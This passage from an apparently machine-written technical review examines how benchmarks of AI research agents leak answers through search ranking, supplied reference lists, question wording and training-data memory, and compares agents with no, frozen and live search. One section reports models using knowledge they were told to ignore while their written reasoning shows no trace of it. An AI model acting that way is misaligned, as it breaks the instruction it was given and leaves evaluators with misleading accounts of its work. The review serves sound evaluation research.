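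Some of the bias may not be hindsight, though. No two papers match perfectly, and if one is written more clearly, that may make it both rank higher at the cutoff and become prominent later. To isolate hindsight, a tester could run the same pairs through a search engine built before the cutoff and count only the difference in bias between the two engines.

The bias can't have changed OWE-Bench scores much, because search barely changed them. On five tasks, Cole and colleagues told two models to research earlier work before writing any code. The models searched in 79 of 80 runs, but their average reward differed by 0.000 from that of runs without web access (95% interval −0.035 to 0.035). These were engineering tasks, and the agents often named the relevant method before they searched. A rediscovery test is probably more sensitive to the bias, because one highly ranked paper can supply half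 the answer, but OWE-Bench doesn't measure how much more sensitive.

### Older and simpler search methods

Paleka and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is TF-IDF, a word-matching method similar to BM25, which learns nothing from clicks or links. The tester should still calculate how rare each word is using only documents from before the cutoff. The other is an older embedding model, which cannot have learned about anything that happened after its release.

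They warn that either remedy may make search much worse, as BM25 did for GPT-5 in BrowseComp-Plus.

Leaving citation counts out of the ranking may not make search worse. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tested how well search methods find the papers that a passage should cite. Adding citation counts to the ranking generally made the search find fewer of the right papers, whatever weight the counts had.

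For a recent cutoff, the best compromise is probably to search with an embedding model released shortly before it and use no citation or click data. No comparable embedding model existed in 2015, so a tester with a cutoff in that year has to choose between hindsight and poor search.

Running the test with both a current and an older search engine shows whether the choice of engine affects the score. If the scores are the same, ranking hindsight is probably not inflating them. A lower score with the older engine is ambiguous, because the agent may have lost a hint or just had a worse search tool.

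### Papers chosen from the source paper's references

Testers can give away more by choosing the documents themselves. An agent that has to combine two papers from a collection of 190,000, roughly the size of ScholarCatalyst's, has about 18 billion possible pairs to choose from. If the tester instead supplies 50 papers that the source paper cites, only 1,225 pairs remain. Even if all 50 papers predate the cutoff, the list still comes from the finished project.

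Several benchmarks for research ideas supply such lists. *AI Idea Bench 2025* (2025) pairs 3,495 conference papers with the earlier papers that inspired them. *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the source paper's bibliography, limited to works published before that paper. The model sees only titles and abstracts, under neutral labels such as ref-001, and proposes five hypotheses. A second model judges whether each hypothesis matches the source paper's real idea.

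The test covers 643 papers from a machine-learning conference and five Nature-family journals. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the real idea with 13.3% of its hypotheses on average. A pipeline in which four models reviewed one another's proposals and picked the best reached 36.0%. For more than half of the papers, though, both the pipeline and the best single models matched the real idea with at least one of their five hypotheses.

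We can't tell how much of this success comes from the list, because every run had it. Ajith and colleagues come closest to comparing such a list with a wider collection. They give models a paper's influential references, about three on average, and ask them to write its title and abstract. A judge model then rates how similar the result is to the real paper, from 1 to 10.

| Text compared with the real paper | Average similarity |
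|---|---|
| A random paper from the same arXiv category | 1.27 |
| One of the influential references, chosen at random | 4.31 |
| GPT-5's attempt, from the influential references | 5.64 |
| GPT-5's attempt, with related papers added | 5.59 |
| GPT-5 agent's attempt, with access to the whole earlier corpus added | 5.86 |

Submitting one reference unchanged scores 3.04 points more than submitting a random paper, and GPT-5's own work on the references adds another 1.33. Most of the similarity therefore seems to come from the list of references, although the points may not be evenly spaced.

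Access to the whole corpus adds just 0.22 points, but GPT-5 also had the list in every run. Without a run in which it had only the corpus, this result doesn't show that the list is harmless or that the corpus is useless.

One of their examples shows how a list of references can point to an idea. The real paper, from September 2025, finds a direction in a language model's internal activations that indicates whether a question is answerable. Most of its six influential references are about question answering or what models know, but one shows that models represent true and false statements along a line. A GPT-5 agent with a training cutoff a year before the paper combined these ideas and proposed almost the same study, which scored 9 out of 10. GPT-4o had the same references but proposed a system for handling false assumptions in questions, which scored 4, so the model still had to make the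 connection itself.

*INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work a supplied list saves. Its agents get a description of an open problem and can search only papers from more than three months before the source paper, whose bibliography is hidden. Across 476 computer-science papers, the best agent, Claude Opus 5, submitted on average 21.5% of the earlier works that the team had labelled as important to the source paper. In 17.4% of cases, its searches found none of them. The labels include only works that the source paper cites, so an agent that takes a different but sound route gets no credit. *MUSES* (2026) also finds that information about a specific project makes it much easier to recover the sources of the resulting paper.

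A tester could measure the value of the source paper's reference list by giving two groups of agents the same question and the same number of papers. One group would get papers from the list, and the other would get papers from a search of everything published before the cutoff. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran their idea generator on both a live scholarly index and a fixed graph of papers. But the two settings also differ in how the system builds its set of papers, and the team does not treat them as a controlled comparison.

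Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the eight papers while holding the rest of the process fixed. Average quality and novelty changed little, but the direction of the ideas changed more. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on all four parts (the motivation, core idea, approach and validation). A hand-picked list may therefore do little to raise scores for general quality, but it probably does far more to raise scores for agreement with the source paper, which rediscovery tests measure.

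### Questions that imply their own answers

Even with a fair ranking and a broad collection, a question can reveal information about its answer. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage and illustrate it with a time traveller from 2035 who asks you to predict whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no.

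Real forecasting tests contain the same flaw. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that answers in 2025 and knows the outcome is settled can rule out yes, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. One dataset kept only questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a yes could have settled that question so early. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for this reason.

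Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because reporters write about things that happened. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this unless it had happened. On yes-or-no questions from that dataset, even weak classifiers reached more than 80% accuracy.

An agent told to find a method that beats a baseline can infer that one exists, because the testers built the task from a published success. The original researchers had no such assurance, which matters most in deciding whether to give up.

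Suppose one in five problems of a certain kind is solvable, and each attempt at a solvable one succeeds 30% of the time. After five failures, the chance that the problem is solvable has dropped to:

0.2 × 0.7⁵ / (0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 4%

After five failed attempts, a researcher might sensibly move on, but an agent that knows the task came from a success has good reason to try again. The test is then weak evidence of whether the agent can recognise a dead end.

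The choice of task can reveal still more. Ding and colleagues ranked candidate source papers mainly by their number of influential citations. An agent that knew this could infer that the problem has a solution other researchers found useful.

The wording of a question can also point to a particular answer. The question in the *Lost in the Middle* task, for example, suggests that position affects accuracy. For the invented coding-model result, "Can a few hundred training examples make models report failed tests?" reveals the kind of method and the amount of data, while "How can we make models report failed tests?" reveals little.

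Careful rewriting doesn't always remove such hints. Ding and colleagues had one model write each problem description without naming the solution, then had a second model try to guess the source paper. For a problem in spectral imaging, the second model couldn't name the paper but worked out that the solution probably used Mamba, a type of neural network for long sequences. *Graph2Idea* (2026) instead gives every system the source paper's title and abstract. This treats the systems equally, but it can't test whether any of them would have come up with the idea.

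Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that these flaws inflated anyone's results, and that flaws shared by all models may not change their ranking. In forecasting, if the average Brier score is 0.20 (an invented figure), perfect answers on 3.8% of otherwise average questions would improve it by only 0.0076, and perfect answers on 10% would improve it by 0.02. Such hints are far more common in research tasks, but each is usually worth less, because knowing that some method works doesn't tell the agent which one.

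Testers can measure the effect of wording by comparing a model's results on two versions of a question, one written from the source paper and one written by someone who has read only the earlier literature. They can also withhold all documents and test how well a model answers from the question alone, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-6 Sol.

Knowing that the task exists is harder to control for. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the tester could have confirmed any possible outcome by the time of the test. A research benchmark could similarly choose its problems before anyone knows the results, or include real projects in which the method failed. If an agent claims success about as often on the failed projects as on the others, it is probably assuming that every task has a solution.

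## When the model already knows what the snapshot hides

A snapshot limits what an agent can look up, but not what its model learned in training. Testers therefore have to match the task to both the model and the documents.

### The order of dates

In a clean test, three dates come in this order:

training cutoff < snapshot cutoff ≤ date the answer became public

The last two can fall on the same day if the snapshot excludes that whole day.

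If the model's training cutoff falls between the snapshot cutoff and the answer's publication, the model can't have read the answer, but it may know recent papers that are missing from the snapshot. This can happen when testers set the snapshot cutoff early to leave a margin. The agent then starts with more literature than the testers intended.

BioStudyBench follows the full order. The training cutoffs of its tested models range from September 2025 (Qwen3.8 27B) to June 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5), just before its first source papers appeared. Li and colleagues note that this separation will end once a tested model's training cutoff passes September 2026. They would then have to build new tasks from newer papers.

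Training cutoffs are somewhat uncertain. Developers often give only the month, and a model may pick up later material in training after the main run. Sources also disagree. Li and colleagues list published cutoffs for Qwen3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but *RAP* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on research trends, lists no documented cutoff for either.

The release date is a safer limit than the training cutoff, because a model unchanged since its release can't have learned anything later. But testers lose some tasks by using it. GPT-6 Sol has a training cutoff of 20 April 2026 and came out on 22 September, so a tester who uses the release date loses five months of new papers.

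### How a newer model spoils a clean task

In the invented coding-model example, the answer became public on 3 March 2026, and the snapshot stops at the start of that day. Suppose the tester runs three models on the task:

| Model | Training data ends | Released | What it may have read | Clean test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 November 2025 | February 2026 | Version 1 of the related paper | Yes |
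| B | March 2026, day unknown | June 2026 | Possibly the repository, the forum post and the source paper | Treat as no |
| C | 30 June 2026 | September 2026 | All of these, plus the related paper's April abstract | No |

Model A rediscovers the result in 4 of 20 runs. When model C comes out, the tester runs it on the same snapshot, and it succeeds in 11 of 20. Model C may be better at research, or it may have memorized the paper in training. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, even though the snapshot hasn't changed.

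An earlier snapshot cutoff wouldn't help, because it would remove papers from the search results but not from the model's memory. The tester needs a new task whose answer came out after 30 June 2026. Both models can attempt that task, so the newest model in a comparison determines which tasks are usable.

### How much agents answer from memory

*LiveBrowseComp* measures how many questions agents can answer with all their tools switched off. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp, counting a question as correct if any of four attempts was right, so a single attempt would score lower. It also reached 44.5% on the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, where five other models scored between 19.7% and 25.5%.

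The six models averaged 6.2% when they could search only the distractors in BrowseComp-Plus, down from 26.1% without tools. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The distractors seem to have led the agents away from answers they could have given from memory. A low score when searching a snapshot is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the answer.

A model's memory can also guide its searches. In logs from BrowseComp-Plus, more than half of the agents' queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. In a rediscovery test, a model that partly remembers the source paper could search for exactly the right earlier work, and its log would look like good research.

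To reduce the role of memory, the team wrote 335 new questions. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark, such as a newly disclosed software flaw. Checkers looked for older pages that would support the same answer and dropped a question if those pages could replace all its recent evidence. Without tools, all 11 models scored below 2% on these questions.

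With search, the models scored 28% to 43% on the new questions, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. The new questions were no harder for people, who solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. Memory therefore probably accounts for much of the difference in the models' scores.

The dates explain only part of it, because the team also left out well-known events. A model may know little about an obscure film or earthquake even if it predates the training cutoff. The questions will also become outdated as developers train models on data from 2026.

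### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Testers could use far more tasks if a model would, when asked, ignore everything it knows from after a given date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 forecasting questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before the models' earliest training cutoff and 276 resolved after the latest.

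The instruction was to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If it had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Widely reported events such as elections may be harder for a model to set aside.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little further difference. About 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later information, but the gap remained. The three models trained specifically for reasoning referred to later information slightly less often than the other six, but had a larger gap (0.097 against 0.067). An agent's log can therefore contain no reference to later information even when the model has used what it remembers.

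Some of the remaining 52% may have other causes, because the two groups contain different questions and the later ones could be harder. Comparing two models on the same questions gives better evidence. For outcomes from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. DeepSeek's training data ran to about the end of that period, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, their scores were similar (0.23 and 0.21).

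DeepSeek therefore seems to have used knowledge it was instructed to ignore. That knowledge may have been the outcomes themselves or just general news from those months.

### Separating memory from recent knowledge

A common check for memorised answers is to compare a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a model's forecasts can get worse after the cutoff even if it never memorised an outcome, because its knowledge of the world near the cutoff becomes outdated as time passes.

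They scored five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff. None could have memorised these outcomes, but four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score measured against a human crowd's forecasts. The 52% gap also comes from comparing earlier and later questions, so it does not measure memory alone.

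What a tester wants to know is how much memory improved the score. Zhang and Stadie define this inflation, B, over questions with outcomes from before the training cutoff:

B = average error without memorised outcomes − average measured error

Nobody can observe the first term directly. Zhang and Stadie prove that a model's forecasts and the outcomes alone can't determine B, no matter how many questions the test includes. For example, a measured Brier score of 0.15 is compatible with any inflation from 0 to 0.85. The tester needs information from outside the test, and Zhang and Stadie propose two sources.

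One is a control model that can't have memorised any of the outcomes but whose performance changes with time in the same way:

B = (target's later error − target's earlier error) − (control's later error − control's earlier error)

Suppose the target's error rises from 0.12 to 0.20 after its training cutoff, while the control's rises from 0.19 to 0.22 over the same questions (invented figures). The inflation is the difference between the two rises, 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05, so the target's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. This estimate depends on the control. For one Qwen model, it was 0.055 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, but not significantly above zero with the better-matched GPT-5.

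The other source of evidence is the training cutoff. A model's general knowledge should fade gradually, while its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error at that date suggests leakage. This method measures leakage only near the cutoff, and correcting the whole score requires further assumptions.

Zhang and Stadie tested the method by planting a leak. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, but gave only one copy documents stating the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions. Its advantage grew with the number of documents per question, reaching 0.063 in Brier score with 64 documents. At the artificial cutoff, the error of the copy with the leak jumped by 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the other copy. The true inflation averaged only 0.024, so the jump revealed the leak but overstated its size.

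Among the commercial models, only GPT-5.5 had a clear jump, of 0.078 at its December 2025 training cutoff. With different control models, the jump was 0.034 and not statistically significant. Five other models had no significant leakage at the dates tested, but these tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.10 or more.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort a model's score. Suppose a model with no such memory would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth raises it to 70% and cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09. The reduction is largest when the outcome was surprising, and surprising results are what a test of discovery is usually meant to find.

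The jump test also works on tasks with a pass or fail score. On 1,055 dated programming problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had a significant jump at its own training cutoff and at none of the other dates tested. Applying the test to research tasks would be harder because it needs many similar tasks from before and after the cutoff. BioStudyBench has only 25 tasks, all from after the cutoffs.

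### Using models older than the source papers

Testers can avoid an adjustment by using an older model. *ScholarCatalyst* built its main agents on GPT-4.1 and o3, whose training cutoffs are in June 2024, because all of its source papers date from 2025 or later. It also ran Claude Fable 5.1, whose cutoff is June 2026, but reported those results separately.

With the same type of agent, Claude Fable 5.1 placed 51% of the helpful papers for the projects' central questions in its top 20, compared with 37% for GPT-4.1. The gap was smaller for questions about particular subfields (49% to 43%). The source papers cite nearly all of the helpful papers for the central questions, but far fewer of those for the subfield questions. A model that had memorized the source papers' reference lists would show this pattern, but a better model might show it too.

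The obvious drawback is that testers learn about models that are no longer the best. Older models also disappear when their providers withdraw them.

*ScholarCatalyst* is designed to be updated for newer models. A program drafts a new task from any arXiv paper, but one of the paper's lead researchers still has to check it. The team needed 184 researchers to produce the current set.

### Moving the cutoff forward

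Testers can repeat a task with several cutoffs. In RAP, Wu and colleagues ask the same questions with cutoffs six months apart, from January 2024 to July 2026. At each cutoff, the agent can search only the papers first submitted before that date, out of a collection of 356,357 arXiv papers on AI.

One question is whether work on recovering people's shape and movement from images will make up a larger share of 3D human reconstruction research over the next six months. A second version, posed after those six months, is whether the share rose, and the agent can then search the papers from that period.

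With a series of cutoffs, testers can look separately at periods that began after a model's release. The first such period starts in January 2025 for two small Llama models from 2024, and in January 2026 for gpt-oss-120b, which was released in August 2025. Only five of the 11 models have any such period. GPT-6 Sol has none. Its first will be the half-year ending in June 2027, and newer models will probably have replaced it by then.

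The five models forecast no better than chance in these periods, but they also did no better than chance across all periods combined. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about memory, because the models had hardly any forecasting success that memory could explain.

The results for GPT-6 Sol are more informative because four of the five half-years it had to judge ended before its training cutoff, so it had probably trained on many of the papers involved. Even so, without search it was right only 52% of the time about whether a topic's share had risen, when guessing would get 50%. With search, it was right 73% of the time.

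A model can have trained on the relevant papers without having learned the answer, because the answer comes from counting papers across a whole field and no single paper states it. A finding in a paper's abstract is probably much easier to memorize, so a task made from a source paper needs stricter date control than a counting question does.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that search cutoffs don't remove what a model learned in training, or later information in revised abstracts.

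### Tasks from unpublished research

If nobody has published the answer, neither the search engine nor the training data should contain it. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public. Staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute helped run the study and supplied one paper, about the personalities that language models adopt. The other, from a group that included University of Toronto researchers, is about detecting when a model for tabular data has become unreliable.

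For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central research question, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and six days to write its own paper. The team didn't need a snapshot, because the findings were not online. The agent had full access to the live web, including current papers, code and websites, none of which a snapshot provides in full.

Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the two agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

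The method takes a lot of expert time. The original researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets and graded the papers. Each review takes days of work by someone who knows the question well, so the team could study only two papers. At two days per review (an invented figure), grading eight models once on each of 25 tasks, the size of BioStudyBench's main comparison, would take 400 days.

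The graders also know that an AI wrote the paper, and they may favour their own approach. Bringing in other experts would reduce this bias, but they would need longer to learn the subject, and more people would see the unpublished findings.

Grading takes less work when the unpublished answer is a measurement. In Tu and colleagues' unpublished laboratory tasks, for example, a program can score the rankings against the measured results. This works only for questions with a fixed form of answer, so it doesn't suit the two conference papers, which asked for new methods.

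Unpublished tasks also expire once the paper comes out. The paper on personalities became public after the runs, so an agent with web access could now find it, and future models may train on it. To reuse the question, testers would need a snapshot and a model training cutoff that are both from before its release.

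## How much of real research survives behind a cutoff

A tester can estimate how much a cutoff lowers an agent's score by running the same agent on the same tasks with no search, with frozen search (a dated index or snapshot) and with live search. The runs without search show what the agent can do from its training alone. If frozen search raises the score, the older literature helps. If live search raises it further, the cutoff has removed something useful, which may be ordinary literature or the answer itself.

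### Fifty-one proofs under three conditions

Miao and colleagues made this comparison with PACE on the 51 published results in ResearchProofBench. They kept the model (GPT-5.6 Sol), the settings and the scoring the same.

Each proof has between 6 and 17 hidden checkpoints, whose weights add up to 100. GPT-6 Astra graded the claims at each checkpoint from 0 to 4. The proof score gives partial credit for these claims, and a stricter measure counts only the checkpoints that the agent proved in full. The grader also decided whether the argument as a whole was a complete proof. It could follow a different route from the published proof, but an agent can't get credit by citing the result it has to prove.

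| Search | Proof score | Checkpoints proved in full, by weight | Complete proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.28 | 54.55% | 18 of 51 (35.3%) |
| Frozen, older abstracts only | 75.16 | 60.75% | 20 of 51 (39.2%) |
| Live web | 80.82 | 68.90% | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |

How much of the benefit of live search survives the cutoff depends on the measure. Compared with no search, live search adds 10.54 points to the proof score and frozen search adds 4.88, or nearly half as much. But live search also adds 11 complete proofs, while frozen search adds only two.

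One possible reason is that an abstract can suggest an approach, which earns partial credit, but rarely states the exact conditions needed to finish a proof. Full papers state those conditions. The source paper also contains the finished proof, so looking up the answer there would produce the same pattern.

### What each gain includes

The gain from frozen search measures how much older abstracts helped this agent. It probably understates the value of the older literature, because the agent could not read full papers, books or journal-only articles. The model had also seen much of that literature in training, so some of the 18 proofs it produced without search may already depend on it.

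The further gain from live search has at least three causes. Suppose the task is to prove that an algorithm converges at a certain rate:

- The agent finds the source paper and copies its proof.
- It finds a paper from after the cutoff that proves a useful lemma more simply.
- It opens a 2015 paper and reads the full statement of a theorem that the abstract only mentions.

All three could turn a partial proof into a complete one, but copying the proof defeats the test. The later lemma is legitimate help for someone working today, but the original team did not have it. Only the 2015 theorem was available to researchers at the time but not through PACE's frozen search.

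Miao and colleagues acknowledge that live sources can include the published solutions. The scores are consistent with all nine extra proofs being copies, and also with all nine coming from legitimate reading. If all nine were copies, the frozen search didn't deprive the agent of any complete proofs that it should have had.

### How far 51 tasks can go

The comparison has one run per task in each condition, and the totals don't show how many tasks changed in each direction. PACE and another system, Iteris, give some idea of how much results vary. With the same frozen search, PACE alone completed six proofs and Iteris alone completed three.

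If the runs with no search and with frozen search also disagree on nine tasks, the standard error of the difference in their completion rates is:

√9 / 51 ≈ 5.9 percentage points

The observed difference of 3.9 points could easily be chance. At the same rate of disagreement, a tester would need about 460 tasks for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error.

Live search found nine more proofs than frozen search, which is stronger evidence. Even if live search missed four proofs that frozen search found, and found 13 that frozen search missed, a gap that large would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. If it missed five or more, chance would be harder to rule out.

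These calculations treat the tasks as independent, but the 51 tasks come from only 24 papers. One paper supplied four tasks, so if it is easy to find online, an agent could find the answers to all four.

### Conditions that would separate the causes

A tester could separate the causes by adding one kind of material at a time:

| What the agent can search | What this adds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | |
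| Abstracts from before the cutoff | Older abstracts |
| Full texts of the same papers | The details that abstracts leave out |
| A web snapshot from before the cutoff | Books, journal articles, code and other pages |
| The live web without any document that contains the answer | Later work |
| The live web | The answer |

Miao and colleagues tested no search, search over older abstracts, and search over the full live web. A condition with the full text of older papers would be the easiest to add, because arXiv keeps the full text of old versions. If that condition produced most of the nine extra proofs, the main problem would be the restriction to abstracts, and the cutoff itself would do little harm.

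Removing the answer from the live web is much harder because a blocklist can miss copies. Any missed copy would make later work look more useful than it is.

The search engine should stay the same throughout, since a better engine alone added 14 points to GPT-5's score on BrowseComp-Plus. The size of each gain may also depend on the order of the conditions. For example, full texts may add little for an agent that already has a later survey of the same theorems.

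All this takes many runs. Six conditions with five runs on each of the 51 tasks would come to 1,530.

Another check needs no new runs. In their review, Miao and colleagues already distinguish retrieved text that supplies a usable theorem from text that supplies the requested answer. A reviewer could apply the same categories to the live runs and count how many of the new proofs came after the agent retrieved a page containing the published proof. This would show how often the agent saw the answer, but not whether it could have finished the proof without it.

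### Engineering with and without search

Cole and colleagues ran a much larger study of whether search helps. Five models attempted each of the 26 OWE-Bench tasks eight times with search over the web snapshot and eight times without, for a total of 2,080 runs. The instructions differed only in a short section on web access.

The average reward was 0.003 higher with search (95% interval −0.011 to 0.018), on a scale where 1 is the estimated best attainable result. None of the 26 tasks showed a clear difference after correction for multiple testing.

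However, the agents searched in only 13% of the runs in which they could. The study therefore measures the effect of offering search, which may be much smaller than the effect of using it. If search affects only the runs that use it, the average effect in those runs is:

0.003 / 0.13 ≈ 0.02

The same division stretches the interval to about −0.08 to 0.14, so search could have helped considerably in the runs that used it.

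In the follow-up, Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to research first. This largely deals with the problem, because nearly every run included a search and the average reward still did not change. The agents without web access got the same instruction but had to rely on their existing knowledge and files. The follow-up covered only five tasks, and its comparison runs took place two days later.

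### What the agents used from the web

Search may have had so little effect because the models already knew most of what they found. Cole and colleagues reviewed 363 runs that used the web, including 94 by Grok and some from a pilot of the follow-up. The reviewers did not know which model produced a run or how it scored.

Retrieved content changed the final work in 110 runs, or 30%. The reviewers judged that it helped in 72 of these, made no difference in three, had an unclear effect in 35 and harmed none. But in three other runs, the agents spent at least two hours on ideas from the web before dropping them.

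The agents used 180 retrieved ideas in their final work. Of these, 132 (73%) also appeared in the same model's runs without search. Search may still have helped with those ideas, since a model that comes up with a method in one of eight offline runs might use it more reliably if it can look it up.

Much of the useful material was technical detail. In one run, Opus had already planned a faster GPU program but needed the exact syntax of an instruction. It looked this up and had a faster working version nine minutes later. General methods did not always work as well. Sol implemented a published shortcut for calculating exponentials, found that it was 2% to 20% slower on its hardware, and abandoned it.

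### Why this does not make the literature useless

OWE-Bench would probably show little benefit from search even if search were valuable in most research, because of how Mercor chose the tasks. Reviewers accepted a task only if adapting the public work still left substantial engineering to do. Where possible, the task writers ran the closest public tools, and none scored above 0.259 out of 1. Reviewers also rejected tasks on which leading agents already did well. A task that an agent could solve by finding the right paper would have had little chance of being accepted.

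The ban on downloads also made search less useful. An engineer who finds a good library can normally install it, but these agents could only read about it and rebuild the useful parts.

Engineering may also need less reading than other research. An agent trying to speed up a database can test a half-remembered method by measuring the result, while an agent writing a proof has no similarly quick way to test a half-remembered theorem. The OWE-Bench scores also don't measure novelty.

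The study also has no live-web condition. It compares searching a recent snapshot with not searching at all, so it can't show what an agent loses when a tester replaces the live web with a snapshot.

### Stored pages against the live web

Bosse and colleagues compared live pages with the stored pages in RetroSearch by running 11 models on the 89 tasks in Deep Research Bench. The agents attempted every task twice in each condition. Scores run from 0 to 1, but the team estimates that even a perfect agent would get about 0.8, because some of the grading is subjective or mistaken.

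| Model | Live web | RetroSearch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
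| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the 11 models scored lower with RetroSearch's stored pages than on the live web, and the average drop across all 11 was about 0.03. The order of the models stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo and o3 was nearly identical, at 0.24 on the live web and 0.23 with stored pages. RetroSearch therefore looks good enough to track large improvements between models, but not to rank models whose scores are close. For example, o3 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.06 on the live web, but the two tied at 0.46 with stored pages.

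The average loss is small, but it combines effects that work in opposite directions. If the crawl missed a page with key information, every agent that needed it would fail. If it missed a misleading page, the task would become easier. Bosse and colleagues consider the second kind of gap harder to avoid, because a tester can predict the path to the right answer more easily than all the paths to wrong ones. RetroSearch also removes some common problems with the live web, because stored pages never go offline or block an agent.

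The team collected all the results within two months, so few pages had time to change. The comparison therefore mainly measures what is lost when stored pages replace live ones. It provides little evidence about the effect of an early cutoff, which also removes months or years of new literature. It also does not cover sites that respond to input, since the agents could only read static text in both conditions.

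The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger agent may look for pages that the crawl did not capture. The updated leaderboard can't be used to test this. According to FutureSearch (2025), it uses the frozen pages, but its scores are not comparable with the original ones because the tasks were revised and the agent design is different.

### Abstracts and full texts

Several other studies have measured what agents lose without full papers, and the loss depends on the task. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) tested whether a search system could find the paper behind a specific claim about *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba. When the paper's abstract lacked the evidence for the claim, adding passages from full texts improved the results for 46.6% of queries and worsened them for 8.0%. When the abstract already had the evidence, there was little room for improvement.

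Full texts made less difference to *Affinage* (2026), a system that summarises what is known about how genes work. With full texts, it extracted 1,075 findings on 76 genes, 16.2% more than the 925 it extracted from abstracts. The reading stage used about 15 times as many tokens, and the summaries were no better overall. A judge model rated the full-text version better in 20 cases, the abstract-only version better in 24, and the two equal in 33. But the team could get the full text of only about 46% of the cited papers, so complete access might have helped more.

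The set-up of *ScholarCatalyst* also partly explains why full texts had only a small effect. The agent could still search only abstracts, so the extra text could not directly help it find a paper. Reading and searching shared the same five rounds, and the reading tool returned at most 12,000 characters at a time, about 41% of the body of a typical paper.

*MagTrace* (2026) reports a larger gain for a system that looks up the magnetic order of materials in published papers. On 18 test materials, the same model scored 0.548 from memory, 0.676 with a simple search over abstracts, and 0.839 when it could search four databases repeatedly and read open-access papers. The last step added both more searching and full texts, so the 0.163-point gain does not measure the value of full texts alone.

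These results suggest that abstracts are often enough for a general summary, but not when an agent needs a specific fact or condition. Proofs and experiments usually depend on such details. For these tasks, a tester who provides only abstracts probably withholds more information than the cutoff requires.

### Live search without a library login

Live search is also an imperfect substitute for what a researcher can read. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents on finding 102 articles that human researchers had already collected in a systematic search. The articles all mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The agents searched once without a university library login and once with one.

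OpenAI's Codex found 42 of the articles without the login and 82 with it. Claude Code's count increased from 15 to 79. Most of the gain came from journals on Wiley's platform, where each agent found 53 of 62 articles with the login, up from 21 for Codex and 12 for Claude Code. These are single runs, but the differences are probably too large to be ordinary variation.

Besides subscriptions, website blocking limited access to articles. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles in the set, while Codex, which the site did not block, found eight.

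Ordinary research would lose less than this task does, because 84 of the 102 articles mention the phrase only in passing, so an agent has to search full texts to find many of them. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which covers full texts, returned 183.

If neither agent had a login, a comparison of frozen and live search would miss most of this loss because both agents would lack the same articles. Similar scores would show only that frozen search is about as good as searching the open web, which can offer far less than a university researcher can read.

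### What each method takes away

The main losses differ in how much these studies reveal about them:

| What the agent loses | Where it happens | What the studies measured |
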